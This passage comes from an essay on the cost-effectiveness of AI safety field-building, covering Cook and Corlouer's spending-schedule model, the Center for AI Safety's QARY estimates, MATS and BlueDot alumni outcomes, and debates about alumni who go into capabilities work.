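Cook imagined a funder who is certain of one forecast, becomes certain of the other and changes schedule. The gain is the increase in U, judged by the new forecast, compared with keeping the old schedule. These are the results for a problem of medium difficulty:

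| Change of forecast | Gain in the main model | Gain in the alternate model |
|---|---|---|
| From medium to short | 20% | 18% |
| From short to medium | 35% | 45% |

Cook's summary lists gains of 40% and 20%, with the 40% for changing from medium to short timelines. The two figures are probably swapped, because in both the worked examples and the later discussion, the larger gain goes to people who were wrongly confident that AGI would come soon.

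Wrongly expecting AGI soon is particularly harmful in the alternate model. A movement that crunches for 2027 uses up people, skills and trust that could have multiplied by 2039. Both kinds of mistake were equally harmful in the opening section's example, where recruits did not bring in further recruits, but with compounding growth, crunching too early is worse. The size of the loss again depends on capacity growing by at least 20% a year.

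Moving from a 40% to a 60% probability that the short-timeline forecast is right hardly changes the best spending schedule, and adjusting the schedule for a shift of less than ten percentage points gains almost nothing. A movement whose members disagree about timelines can therefore plan for a mixture of their forecasts without losing much. An equal mixture of Cook's two forecasts has a median of 2030, with a quarter of the probability after 2041.

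Cook thought further work on timelines would be most valuable to people already convinced that AGI was near, especially if they were giving up growth to crunch. But Cook also thought the movement was crunching too little overall, so someone newly persuaded of short timelines could do a lot of good by crunching, because few others were doing it. Crunching too early also does less harm in practice than in the model, since many kinds of direct work teach people skills they will need later.

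### Guessed inputs and a lost fortune

The main model has about 40 inputs that users can set. Cook supplied the estimates, which Corlouer did not necessarily endorse, and reported spending at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The estimates are loose. For example, Cook's 90% interval for the exponent that determines how quickly returns to research diminish ran from 0.1 to 0.6, so doubling research spending might produce anywhere from 7% to 52% more research. Cook and Corlouer published the model as a tool and urged readers to enter their own numbers.

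Cook and Corlouer considered the model's omission of outside research its biggest weakness, especially for people who expect AGI to take a long time. In the model, the stock of research grows only when the funder pays for it, although universities also do relevant work. The omission hardly matters if outsiders do very little research, and the funder's schedule hardly matters if they do a great deal. In the harder cases between these extremes, the funder might do best to draw outsiders into the subject, a form of field-building whose value the model cannot measure.

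AI progress doesn't speed up safety research in the model either. Cook and Corlouer did not expect this omission to have a large effect, but it matters more now that AI systems do part of the research themselves. If a dollar or a researcher will soon achieve much more with AI's help, some effort is worth saving for that time. The funder in the model also can't delay AGI, for example by supporting laws that slow its development. This limit probably makes influence look less valuable than it is.

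Trammell thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it also has to predict how others will respond, which makes the problem game-theoretic and much harder to solve. Cook accepted the point but thought that people working on AI risk had similar enough goals to count as one actor.

Trammell also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the numerical results unreliable. One involved the optional "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is close, after which the funder can quickly spend some of its remaining money. Cook and Corlouer meant research to be less productive after the warning, so they lowered its exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. But the effect of this change depends on the unit of money. For a funder spending $100 million a year, research after the warning is about a third as productive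 as before if spending is measured in millions, but nearly twice as productive if it is measured in billions.

Cook replied that the main results assume no fire alarm, so this mistake does not affect them. The mistake does cast doubt on a separate finding, that a year's warning would raise U by 56% if the funder could spend a fifth of its money during that year. Cook later acknowledged not having recalculated the fire-alarm results with a corrected method.

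One important input, the funding estimate, was soon out of date. Cook and Corlouer estimated that effective altruists had $32.3 billion and that at least $4 billion of it would go to AI risk. The total included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published the model. Without his money, effective altruists had $15.3 billion. Cook and Corlouer calculated that halving the money for AI risk reduces U by 31%.

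Bankman-Fried's fortune also raised the growth rate that Cook and Corlouer assumed. They had money growing by 20% a year at first, because the movement's wealth had risen from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. Without his fortune, it had grown by only about 6% a year. In the model, less money and slower growth both lower the best spending rate, but it stayed above actual spending even when they assumed 5% growth. In March 2023, after the bankruptcy, Cook was still confident that funders should spend faster, mainly because of AI timelines, but would have changed that view if AGI had seemed unlikely this century.

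## The Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness estimates, 2023

Cook and Corlouer used a single rate for the growth of a movement's capacity, without asking which programmes produce it. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and runs field-building programmes, published estimates for individual programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers three events for working researchers, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four programmes for students. Both also estimate what money achieves when spent on paying a researcher, so field-building and direct work can be compared in the same unit.

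### Quality-adjusted research years

The estimates use a unit called the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work, starting now, by a machine-learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The scientist works on a topic as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling AI systems with specially crafted inputs.

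CAIS weighted all other work relative to this standard. If its staff would trade one hour of a professor's time for ten hours of an otherwise similar scientist's, the professor counts as ten scientists.

| Factor | Meaning | Values in the models |
|---|---|---|
| s, scientist-equivalence | Value of a person's role compared with a research scientist's | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
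| a, ability | Research ability compared with the machine-learning average | 1 for professionals, about 0.9 to 1.5 for students |
| h, labour | Fraction of a full-time year spent on research | Varies over a career |
| v, relevance | Value of the topic compared with adversarial robustness | 10 for trojans, 0 for topics with little bearing on safety |
| p, productivity | Output compared with the person's career peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
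| D, time discount | Value of later research compared with research today | 0.8 after one year, 0.64 after two |
| k, staying | Chance that the person still works in AI | Falls over a career |

Trojans are hidden behaviours that somebody plants in an AI system and can trigger later. Over the 60 years after a programme starts, a participant produces

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) v(t) p(t) D(t) k(t) dt

The benefit of a programme is the participants' total with it minus their total without it. Cost-effectiveness is this benefit divided by the programme's cost in millions of dollars.

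### One student, step by step

The student post starts with a simple hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. They graduate in two years and could then do research for 58 years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and the programme leads those who do to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and all ten add 11.6, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

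That example leaves out the time discount. CAIS values research a year from now at 20% less than research today, which reduces the 58 years to the equivalent of 2.9. The same ten students then add only about 0.6 QARYs, or about three per $1 million.

In the example, students also have the same chance of a research career with or without the programme. In the full models, a programme can raise a student's chance of seriously pursuing safety research (for instance through an internship), then of getting into a top PhD programme, and then of finding a job at a leading institution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme raises a student's overall chance from 2% to 3% and the relevance of the student's later research from 0.1 to 1. The student's expected output is then 0.03 × 1 × 2.9 = 0.086 QARYs with the programme, compared with 0.02 × 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.006 without it. The gain of 0.08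 QARYs is about four weeks of a standard scientist's work, for $20,000.

### How a $5,200 social yields 150 QARYs

A social event on machine-learning safety at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, scored highest. Its result can be calculated from four numbers, which come from the published steps and from a reader who ran the code. About 310 people attended for more than five minutes. Many were professors, so the average attendee counted as 2.2 scientists. CAIS assumed the social raised the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.257, a gain of 0.051. After discounting and the other adjustments, each 60-year career counted as about 4.3 years.

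310 × 2.2 × 0.051 × 4.3 ≈ 150 QARYs

The assumption that a social could make people's research 25% more relevant seems high, but the total would be the same if one or two of the 310 people switched permanently from irrelevant research to trojans. Whether one evening has even that much effect is still a guess. The code also averages the gain over 400 attendees but then multiplies it by about 312. Using the same number in both places would raise the estimate by 28%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

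The social could have a far smaller effect and still be worth its cost. It would need only about a 1% chance of permanently moving one average attendee from irrelevant research to research on trojans to match the cost-effectiveness that CAIS estimated for paying a scientist directly.

However, the $5,200 doesn't include the attendees' time, the same kind of omission that Shah found in estimates for local groups. If each attendee gave up an hour of work worth $250, the social would cost about $83,000 and its rate would fall from 29,000 QARYs per $1 million to about 1,800.

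### The published estimates

The table gives CAIS's figures, with a last column that converts them into years of work by the scientist in the direct-funding comparison.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | Equivalent years of the funded scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 | 1.8 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | 4.3 |
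| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 | 0.3 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | 0.2 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | 0.6 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | 0.08 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Baseline: scientist funded for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | 1 |
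| Baseline: PhD student funded for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | 0.1 |

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a prize competition. The student group is a composite of real groups. MLSS was a CAIS course that CAIS had already replaced.

CAIS called the direct-funding cases, one for a scientist and one for a PhD student, baselines. Both people work on trojans, would otherwise do irrelevant research, and have ten times the average ability. A year of the scientist's time is therefore worth 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs, which small reductions for timing and productivity lower to 84. The PhD student produces much less because CAIS counts a student as a tenth of a scientist and because students are less productive than they will be later.

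All three professional events are more cost-effective than both baselines. Among the student programmes, only the stipends are more cost-effective than the scientist, although the student group comes close. MLSS and Atlas are less cost-effective than even the PhD student. The benefits are modest in absolute terms. The social's 150 QARYs are less than the funded scientist would produce in two years, and it scores so well because it cost almost nothing.

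### Why the estimates differ by a factor of 6,000

Cost per participant explains much of the spread in the estimates. CAIS put it at roughly $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the trojan competition. For the student programmes, CAIS's published calculations imply about $2,000 for the stipends and $80,000 for Atlas, which brought teenagers together for ten days and gave them scholarships. CAIS gave Atlas no credit for its aims beyond technical safety research.

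The weights for different jobs matter almost as much, since a professor counts as much as 100 engineers. Applying these weights raised CAIS's estimate for the social from 180 QARYs to 400 and lowered its estimate for the trojan competition, which attracted many engineers, from 120 to 45. Someone who thinks safety research needs more engineers could reasonably reject this ranking.

Other weights for junior researchers are plausible. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) gives newcomers 30% of the field's average output. Its author, a first-year university student, warns that the calculation probably contains errors. The 30% figure comes from a 1989 study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the work. Those researchers were established academics, so they are an imperfect guide to students. Using 0.3 for a PhD student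 would triple the PhD baseline to about 100 QARYs per $1 million.

Relevance scores can change the results even more. For the trojan competition, CAIS assumed that half of the research by scientists, professors and PhD students was already on trojans and that the rest had a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. The competition raised the average to 5.15. CAIS describes this as 2% of research shifting to trojans, but an average of 5.15 means that only one percentage point of all research shifted, which is 2% of the half that was on other topics.

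CAIS also modelled a hypothetical competition on ways to stop AI systems from seeking power (power aversion). It gave this topic a relevance of 100 and estimated the benefit at 490 QARYs, 19 times that of the trojan competition, even with $15,000 less in prizes. CAIS acknowledged that plausible disagreements about relevance could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold.

CAIS assumed that the three professional events had fairly similar long-term effects on people's research, so their cost-effectiveness ranking depends mostly on costs and on who took part. A workshop, where people present papers, would be as cost-effective as a social if its effect on careers, relative to the social's, were nine times what CAIS assumed.

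### What a 20% discount does to students

CAIS chose a 20% discount rate mainly because new research areas often grow exponentially, which gives early researchers outsized influence. It guessed that if work on understanding how AI systems work internally had started a year earlier, that area would have 20% more researchers. This reasoning resembles Cotton-Barratt's second model, in which work counts for more when little has been done so far. CAIS thought 30% was also plausible and that short timelines would raise the rate. It acknowledged that others might prefer later research because it can use more advanced models and better concepts, much as Ord had argued.

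A constant 20% discount has the same effect as a 20% chance each year that research stops mattering. An average scientist's career is then worth at most 4.5 QARYs if it starts today, but only 0.75 if it starts in eight years, about the time an undergraduate might need to finish a PhD. At a 10% discount, the same careers would be worth 9.5 and 4.1 QARYs, so a long training lag would reduce their value much less.

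The adjustments for timing, productivity and leaving AI research cut the estimates for the professional programs by a factor of about 14. They cut the estimate for the stipends by a factor of about 50, and for Atlas by about 70 because its participants were the youngest. The student group's estimate fell by a factor of only about 20, since some of its members were already PhD students. Before these adjustments, the stipends were more than three times as cost-effective as the trojan competition, but afterwards they were slightly less cost-effective. People who expect the field to have decades left might therefore rank these two programs differently from people who expect it to have a few years.

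### The comparison with direct work

Readers of the student post had trouble seeing how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 QARYs. After learning that a factor of ten came from ability, one reader checked the code, found ability set to 1 in every parameter file, and asked where the factor came from. The post describes it as an assumption that the funder can reliably pick unusually productive researchers.

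Some of the comparisons depend on this assumption. With average ability, the scientist would produce 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million. The student group would then be about eight times as cost-effective as the scientist, and even MLSS would be slightly more cost-effective. A tenfold difference is defensible for researchers with long publication records, since 80,000 Hours also reports large gaps between top performers and their colleagues. It is harder to defend for a PhD student, because CAIS doubted anyone could predict such large differences among people who were not yet professional researchers.

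CAIS may also have underestimated the benefit of direct funding, because it counted changes to programme participants' research for the rest of their careers but stopped counting funded researchers' work when the money ran out. If the scientist kept working on trojans after the first year and someone else paid the salary, the discounted benefit could be up to five times as large. That would raise the rate to about 850 QARYs per $1 million, higher than all four student programmes.

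The omission matters more for the PhD student, whose funding is partly field-building because it trains a researcher. CAIS valued the average PhD graduate at 0.67 scientists. If its other values for this student are kept, a career researching trojans after graduation could add nearly 100 QARYs to the 8.7 that CAIS counted. The real addition would be smaller, because some graduates would change topic or leave, and some would have found other funding. Still, the PhD baseline is a poor measure of direct work, so beating its low figure of 35 QARYs per $1 million should not reassure anyone running a student programme.

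### Where the inputs came from

CAIS warned that most assumptions were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". Its modellers asked people with experience of the programmes what participants had worked on before and after, then adjusted the answers for consistency and for disagreements with CAIS staff. Atlas's organisers were too busy to discuss it, so the modellers leaned towards optimistic guesses, but Atlas still ranked last.

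CAIS also judged the relevance of each topic, although some of the programmes were its own. The poor score for MLSS suggests that CAIS didn't simply favour its own work, but an outside evaluator might have chosen very different weights. A reader of the student post asked which inputs came from CAIS's opinions and which from evidence such as participant surveys. Alumni records can replace some of the guesses. CAIS also recommended comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who didn't take part.

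Some conclusions depend less on these guesses. When CAIS varied wages, fixed costs and graduates' job prospects, the student estimates changed by less than a factor of about three. The stipends' score is 72 times Atlas's, so errors of that size would not reverse their order, although a large error in the relevance scores could. The social's score is less robust because its budget is about $5,000, and higher labour costs could leave no money for an event.

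CAIS published its code and meant the models to support decisions about a portfolio of programmes, not to settle them. The models are useful because a critic can change one number and see how much it affects the estimates. For instance, anyone planning a prize competition can see that the choice of topic probably deserves more thought than the size of the award.

### From a programme to the whole field

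At the social's estimated rate, $1 million would buy 29,000 QARYs. Spending that much would take about 190 socials and 60,000 attendees, and many of the later attendees would presumably have come before. CAIS recognised that socials scale much less well than workshops or prizes. Its formulas for larger budgets rested on informal guesses, which it told readers to treat with scepticism.

Comparing the workshop with a cheaper version gives a rough estimate of marginal returns. With $75,000 less in prizes, the workshop would cost $35,000 and yield 250 QARYs instead of 360. The extra $75,000 therefore buys 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average. By CAIS's figures, this is still almost nine times as many QARYs per dollar as paying the scientist, so the model supports running the workshop at its full size, but it doesn't show whether a tenth workshop would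 be worth the money.

The three professional events together cost about $180,000. Even perfectly accurate estimates for them would be of little help in deciding how a field with more than a thousand workers should divide its effort. QARYs also measure only technical research, so a programme that trains policy staff would score zero no matter how well it worked. CAIS left out interactions between programmes, such as competition for the same mentors.

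Both the number of programmes and their budgets could now grow well beyond what CAIS modelled. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (2026) reports that only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group. CAIS's estimate describes an expensive group at a top university, and groups elsewhere may find fewer suitable students or cost much less. In September 2026 Kairos, which helps train AI safety talent, announced that it had raised $50 million, according to the EA Forum's topic page *Building the field of AI safety*. That is more than 140 times the budget of the student group in CAIS's model, and the model can't show what the last few million dollars would achieve.

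## What training programmes have produced: MATS and BlueDot

CAIS had to guess how much a programme changes people's careers. MATS and BlueDot Impact, two of the field's largest training programmes, now have enough alumni that counts of people and papers can replace some of that guesswork, though they don't measure QARYs. The counts are impressive, but they include people who would have joined the field anyway.

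### How the two programmes work

MATS pairs each newcomer with an experienced researcher from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research, who mentors them on a research project. Its next fellowship will run for 12 weeks from January 2027, mostly in Berkeley and London. Fellows receive $6,400 a month, free housing and meals, money for computing and help from a research manager. Some stay for another 6 to 12 months. According to MATS's analysis of its selection process, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers.

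BlueDot reaches many more people than MATS but spends much less time on each. Participants in its online courses read set material and discuss it in small groups with a facilitator, and BlueDot also helps them look for jobs. Some go on to MATS, which in 2023 expected fellows to know as much as a graduate of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course from which BlueDot grew. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, described this requirement in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), a forum post responding to critics who thought such programmes were growing the field too fast.

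### What the alumni are doing

In August 2026 MATS reported 631 alumni and more than 215 publications, which had been cited over 17,000 times. Of the alumni who finished before 2026, 75% were working in AI safety or security. About 10% had co-founded an active AI safety startup, and alumni had started more than 30 initiatives. Their organisations include Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

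Three months earlier, MATS had reported that 80% were working in safety, but that figure covered only people who finished before 2025. The newer figure may be lower just because it includes recent graduates, who have had less time to find work.

Some people who work on AI safety don't have a job in it. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes for *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), and 72 replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, which aim to make AI systems do what people intend and to limit the harm if they don't. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. A later MATS report on its spring 2024 extension, which had 36 fellows, found that 61% were working full time on AI safety within five months, but only 6% were at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found a job.

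The evidence on publications is also mixed. In the 2024 survey, 68% had published alignment research during or after the programme, most commonly as a LessWrong post. Asked whether the publication would have happened without MATS, 78% of respondents said "possibly" or "probably" not, but the combined figure doesn't show how many said "probably".

MATS surveyed 123 alumni in late 2025. It warned that engaged and successful people were more likely to respond, and it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Some results are hard to interpret. For example, the table of outcomes lists 94% of the newest group at AI safety organisations but also 100% at frontier AI companies. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A better CV or reference mainly helps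 someone get hired. If the number of jobs is fixed, the field gains only to the extent that this person does the job better than the candidate who would otherwise have got it.

BlueDot's total is larger. 80,000 Hours reported in 2026 that nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot had reached, or about 14%, were in full-time AI safety roles. That is close to McAleese's 2025 count for the whole field, about 1,100 full-time equivalents. MATS had 446 alumni around the start of 2026, and 75% of them would be about 330 people. Even if the field had grown by 30% since McAleese's count, these two groups would make up more than nine tenths of it. More likely, many people appear in both totals or hold jobs that McAleese left out.

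### How many careers to credit to BlueDot

80,000 Hours assumes that BlueDot's courses made each of the 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, which gives nearly 100 careers. It evidently means a relative increase of 10%, which is the more cautious reading. If a course raises someone's chance of joining from 50% to 55%, for example, about one in 11 of the people who join do so because of the course, or about 91 of the 1,000. "10% more likely" could also mean an increase of ten percentage points. If a course raises the chance from 10% to 20%, half of the people who join do so because of the course, which gives 500 careers.

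On that reading, about 13% of BlueDot's participants would have ended up in AI safety without it, compared with the 14% who did. To detect that difference by the usual statistical standards, a randomised trial would need about 9,000 people in each group, which is more than BlueDot has taught. If BlueDot were responsible for 30% of the careers, about 900 people in each group would be enough.

The next table applies the break-even rule to the two rates from the opening section and to a third rate of 30%. The assumptions are the same: seven staff for five years, entrants half as productive as the staff, and a one-year training lag.

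| Share of the 1,000 careers due to BlueDot | Careers | Careers per staff-year | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.3 | 8 years |
| 10% | 100 | 2.9 | 1.7 years |
| 30% | 300 | 8.6 | 1.2 years |

Raising the rate from 10% to 30% hardly changes the decision, but cutting it to 1% can reverse the decision. An evaluation therefore only needs to be precise enough to rule out very low rates.

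Counting the facilitators' time makes less difference. If BlueDot taught its 7,000 participants in groups of seven, and each group took 20 hours of a facilitator's time, the facilitators would add about 11 years of work to the 35 staff-years. That would lower the middle estimate from 2.9 to 2.2 careers per year of effort. Courses may also have a longer lag than the table assumes, because many graduates need further training. Each extra year of lag adds a year to the break-even horizon.

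There is little direct evidence for any of the three rates. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, only five of 329 people named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course as one of their four main influences, but the course was new in the years the survey mostly covered. A course could also raise someone's chance of joining by a tenth without being one of the main influences on their career.

### Selection and shared credit

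Selection makes the effect of MATS harder to estimate than that of BlueDot, because MATS accepts only about one applicant in 18 and people who can win such a place have other ways into the field. If 60% of the 446 alumni would have gone into AI safety without MATS, the programme is responsible for about 67 of the roughly 330 who entered the field. If only 30% would have, it is responsible for about 200.

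Many MATS fellows seem to have been heading for AI safety careers already. In 2023 the typical fellow was a master's or PhD student in a technical subject, and MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety forums and job boards. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People this committed would probably have kept looking for a way into the field. MATS may still have helped them start sooner or do better work, but that is worth much less than adding a whole career to the field.

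MATS could measure its effect better by tracking the applicants it nearly accepted. Mentors rank their applicants, and those who just miss an offer go on a waiting list. They should closely resemble the last people accepted. If MATS raised the share working in safety by 20 percentage points, comparing about 90 people from each group would probably be enough to detect the increase. One or two cohorts might provide that many.

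The other difficulty is that several programmes can claim credit for the same person's career. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes interviews with two such people. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo, said it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed Apollo's research agenda and met some of its first staff. He also credited personal grants, encouragement from other researchers and the philanthropic funders who supplied Apollo's starting capital. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood, thought that a Harvard student group and a conversation at one of its retreats had probably made a real difference. He then came to Redwood through MATS, and said an internship there was necessary for his job.

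These people may all be right about what they needed, but their claims can't be added up, as in Shah's example of Alice. A funder that supports several of these programmes should count each career once and divide the total by the programmes' combined cost.

### Mentors' time and the comparison with Redwood

MATS needs about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and most of them would otherwise be doing direct work. MATS's alumni figures don't subtract the work these mentors give up. As an illustration, if each mentor spends five hours a week on fellows for 12 weeks, a cohort takes 6,000 hours of mentors' time, or a little over three years of full-time work. If an hour of a mentor's research is worth five hours of a newcomer's, that time is worth about 17 years of a newcomer's full-time work.

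Whether this is a good trade again depends on how many fellows go into safety because of the programme. If 75% of the fellows go into safety and a fifth of those do so because of the programme, the cohort adds 18 people, who make up for the mentors' time in about a year. If only one in 20 of those who go into safety do so because of the programme, it takes nearly four years.

The real loss of mentors' research time could be smaller, since fellows often do research that their mentors want done and publish it with them. It could also be larger, because mentors interview applicants and some keep supervising during the extension. MATS can't save much time by asking less of mentors. In the 2024 survey, the mentors who helped least were generally those with very little time or less mentoring experience. However, 82% of alumni called the other fellows a significant or the most valuable part of the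 programme, compared with 72% for mentorship, and spending time with other fellows doesn't require a senior researcher.

In an interview for Bergal's essay, Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, described MATS and Redwood as "two different kinds of philosophies" for getting more technical safety research done. Redwood hires researchers and works on the problems itself, while MATS trains people who mostly do their research elsewhere. Shlegeris found it very unclear which had worked better but considered MATS "at the very least competitive". Shlegeris also said that a rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days had turned out badly wrong.

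This testimony is useful because Shlegeris runs Redwood, which does direct work, and might be expected to favour that work. It is still one person's judgement, and Redwood benefits from MATS by hiring people like Kaufman. MATS in turn depends on organisations like Redwood for mentors and jobs, so its success is partly theirs and does not show that a second MATS could replace Redwood. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, concluded more modestly in the same essay that direct work and capacity-building support each other, and that people who do direct work should spend more of their time helping newcomers.

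### Trainees who go on to advance AI capabilities

A training programme can do harm if its graduates use their skills to make AI systems more powerful, because that work may bring transformative AI closer and leave less time for safety research.

In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) was working on capabilities. MATS had first published a figure of 7%, which included people outside the survey's scope, and then corrected it. Two more eligible alumni reported capabilities work after the data cutoff, and including them would raise the figure to 4.1%. Two of these three people worked at Anthropic, one of them on the team that does the initial training of its models. The third was involved with startups meant to improve AI safety.

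More recent data suggest a much higher share. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a commenter who called MATS fellows "our alumni" (probably Kidd) wrote that eight worked in safety for every one in capabilities. If 75% to 80% of all alumni work in safety, that implies 9% or 10% work on capabilities. The ratio comes from career records that MATS has collected over time. These are probably more reliable than a voluntary survey, because alumni who have left for capabilities work may be less inclined to answer one about AI safety.

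Commenters disagreed more about how bad the ratio would have to be for the programme to do net harm than about the ratio itself. In 2023 MATS estimated that one additional typical MATS fellow in safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. It argued that most capabilities researchers work on things of little importance and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. The commenter who gave the 8:1 ratio now thought one new safety researcher could probably offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, but did not consider 10 unreasonable.

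Another commenter gave a hypothetical example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. The capabilities workforce grows by 5% and the safety workforce by 50%, so the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. If a 1% increase in capabilities researchers does as much harm as a 1% increase in safety researchers does good, one safety researcher offsets ten capabilities researchers. But nobody has shown that the two percentages are equally important. One participant in the discussion thought most alignment research is useless, and anyone who shares that view would value a safety researcher much less.

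With eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, the programme does net harm only if each capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. If the harm and the good are equal, capabilities work cancels an eighth of the benefit. No estimate from MATS or its defenders comes near the eightfold threshold.

The ratio could still mislead in either direction, because it describes where alumni work, not how MATS changed their plans. If 80 of 90 alumni work in safety and 10 in capabilities, the ratio is 8:1 regardless of what they would have done without MATS. If 60 would have gone into safety anyway and 15 into capabilities, the programme added 20 people to safety and took five away from capabilities. But if 70 would have gone into safety and two into capabilities, it added ten to safety and eight to capabilities.

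Kidd's post argued that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway, so the programme adds few people to capabilities work. MATS also tried to keep out people without a strong interest in safety by paying much less than industry internships and asking applicants difficult questions about AI risk. These precautions probably reduce the harm, but they also favour people who would have gone into safety regardless, so a programme that selects more carefully may bring fewer additional people into the field.

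The ratio also depends on which jobs count as safety. One commenter worried that research which makes today's models reliable enough to sell could speed up AI development without helping to control much more capable systems. If a quarter of the safety jobs have this effect, reclassifying them lowers the ratio from 8:1 to 2:1. Ngo's *What just happened?* traces how "alignment research" at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic came to help improve capabilities. Kidd discussed the blurred line between safety and capabilities work in a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, according to the show notes.

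### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The most serious charge against capacity-building is that it helped produce the founders of a few AI companies. One commenter on Bergal's essay argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted, loosely speaking, from building the community concerned about existential risk. If they count, the commenter wrote, capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good so far, though it isn't clear that they should count.

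The link is plausible. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that many of the companies' backers feared advanced AI but wanted the power to shape it. It is harder to establish how much the community contributed to each company and what would have happened without that contribution.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it plausible but not obvious that the overall effect had been negative. Habryka argued that if capacity-building gets the blame for the companies, it should also get credit for a community that has warned about AI for years and that people now consult when deciding what to do. Habryka thought this benefit might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. Bergal, writing as abergal, largely agreed. Bergal expected that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks with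 less understanding and less time to prepare, and that slower AI progress would not have bought much useful time.

The two replies are right that costs and benefits should be counted equally broadly, but they don't show that the benefits were larger. Whether they were depends on how much earlier powerful AI arrived because of these companies, and on what people would have done with the extra time. Bergal clearly presented the judgement on both points as an intuition.

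Bergal also argues that a new training programme can speed up AI development far less than the early community could, because so much money and interest now flow into AI from elsewhere. This argument matters more for present decisions. Someone deciding whether to fund another MATS cohort needs to know that cohort's marginal effect, which would not be negative just because the historical average was bad.

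Habryka worried more about differences between programmes, and expected some to be extremely good for the world and others extremely bad. As a rough test, Habryka asked whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power, or instead to positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. By this test, a safety job at an AI company might count against a programme, although MATS would count it as a success.

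Counting jobs also gives a founder the same weight as a junior researcher. A company that greatly speeds up AI could outweigh hundreds of useful careers, and a good safety organisation could be worth dozens of ordinary placements. About a tenth of MATS alumni have co-founded startups, and MATS now has a separate track for founders and field-builders. The work those organisations do in five or ten years may matter more than the 8:1 ratio.

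## Is the present share too low? The evidence of 2025 and 2026

MATS and BlueDot may have been well worth their cost, but that doesn't settle whether the field should now put more people into similar work. In 2026 several funders and career advisers argued that it should. They cited budgets, a survey and reports about which jobs are hard to fill, but much of this evidence is consistent with more than one answer.

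### How much field-building there is now

The most detailed head count is still McAleese's from 2025, with about 600 full-time equivalents at technical organisations and 500 at non-technical ones. The technical group was growing by 21% a year and the non-technical group by roughly 30%. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026.

Neither group corresponds to field-building. The technical list includes MATS (20 FTEs), the shared offices Constellation (18) and LISA (10), and Apart Research (30), which runs research hackathons. The non-technical list includes 15 people at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and Kairos are on neither list.

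The two lists include 93 FTEs of field-builders, about 8% of the total. If the missing organisations employ another 100 people, the share is about 16%. In the invented example from the opening section, a share of 8% would be best if newcomers had 1.8 useful years, and 16% would be best if they had 2.5. Both shares leave out the hours researchers spend mentoring, which also count as field-building.

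The count is rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. He also assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, which makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. McAleese agreed with a reader who thought the figure for 2015 was too high. Another reader noticed that the new count had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the current figures might be 50–100% too low.

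Field-building has a much larger share of the money. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and had 11 staff, a third of the funder's AI grantmaking capacity, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The funder's technical AI safety grants totaled almost the same amount that year, $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

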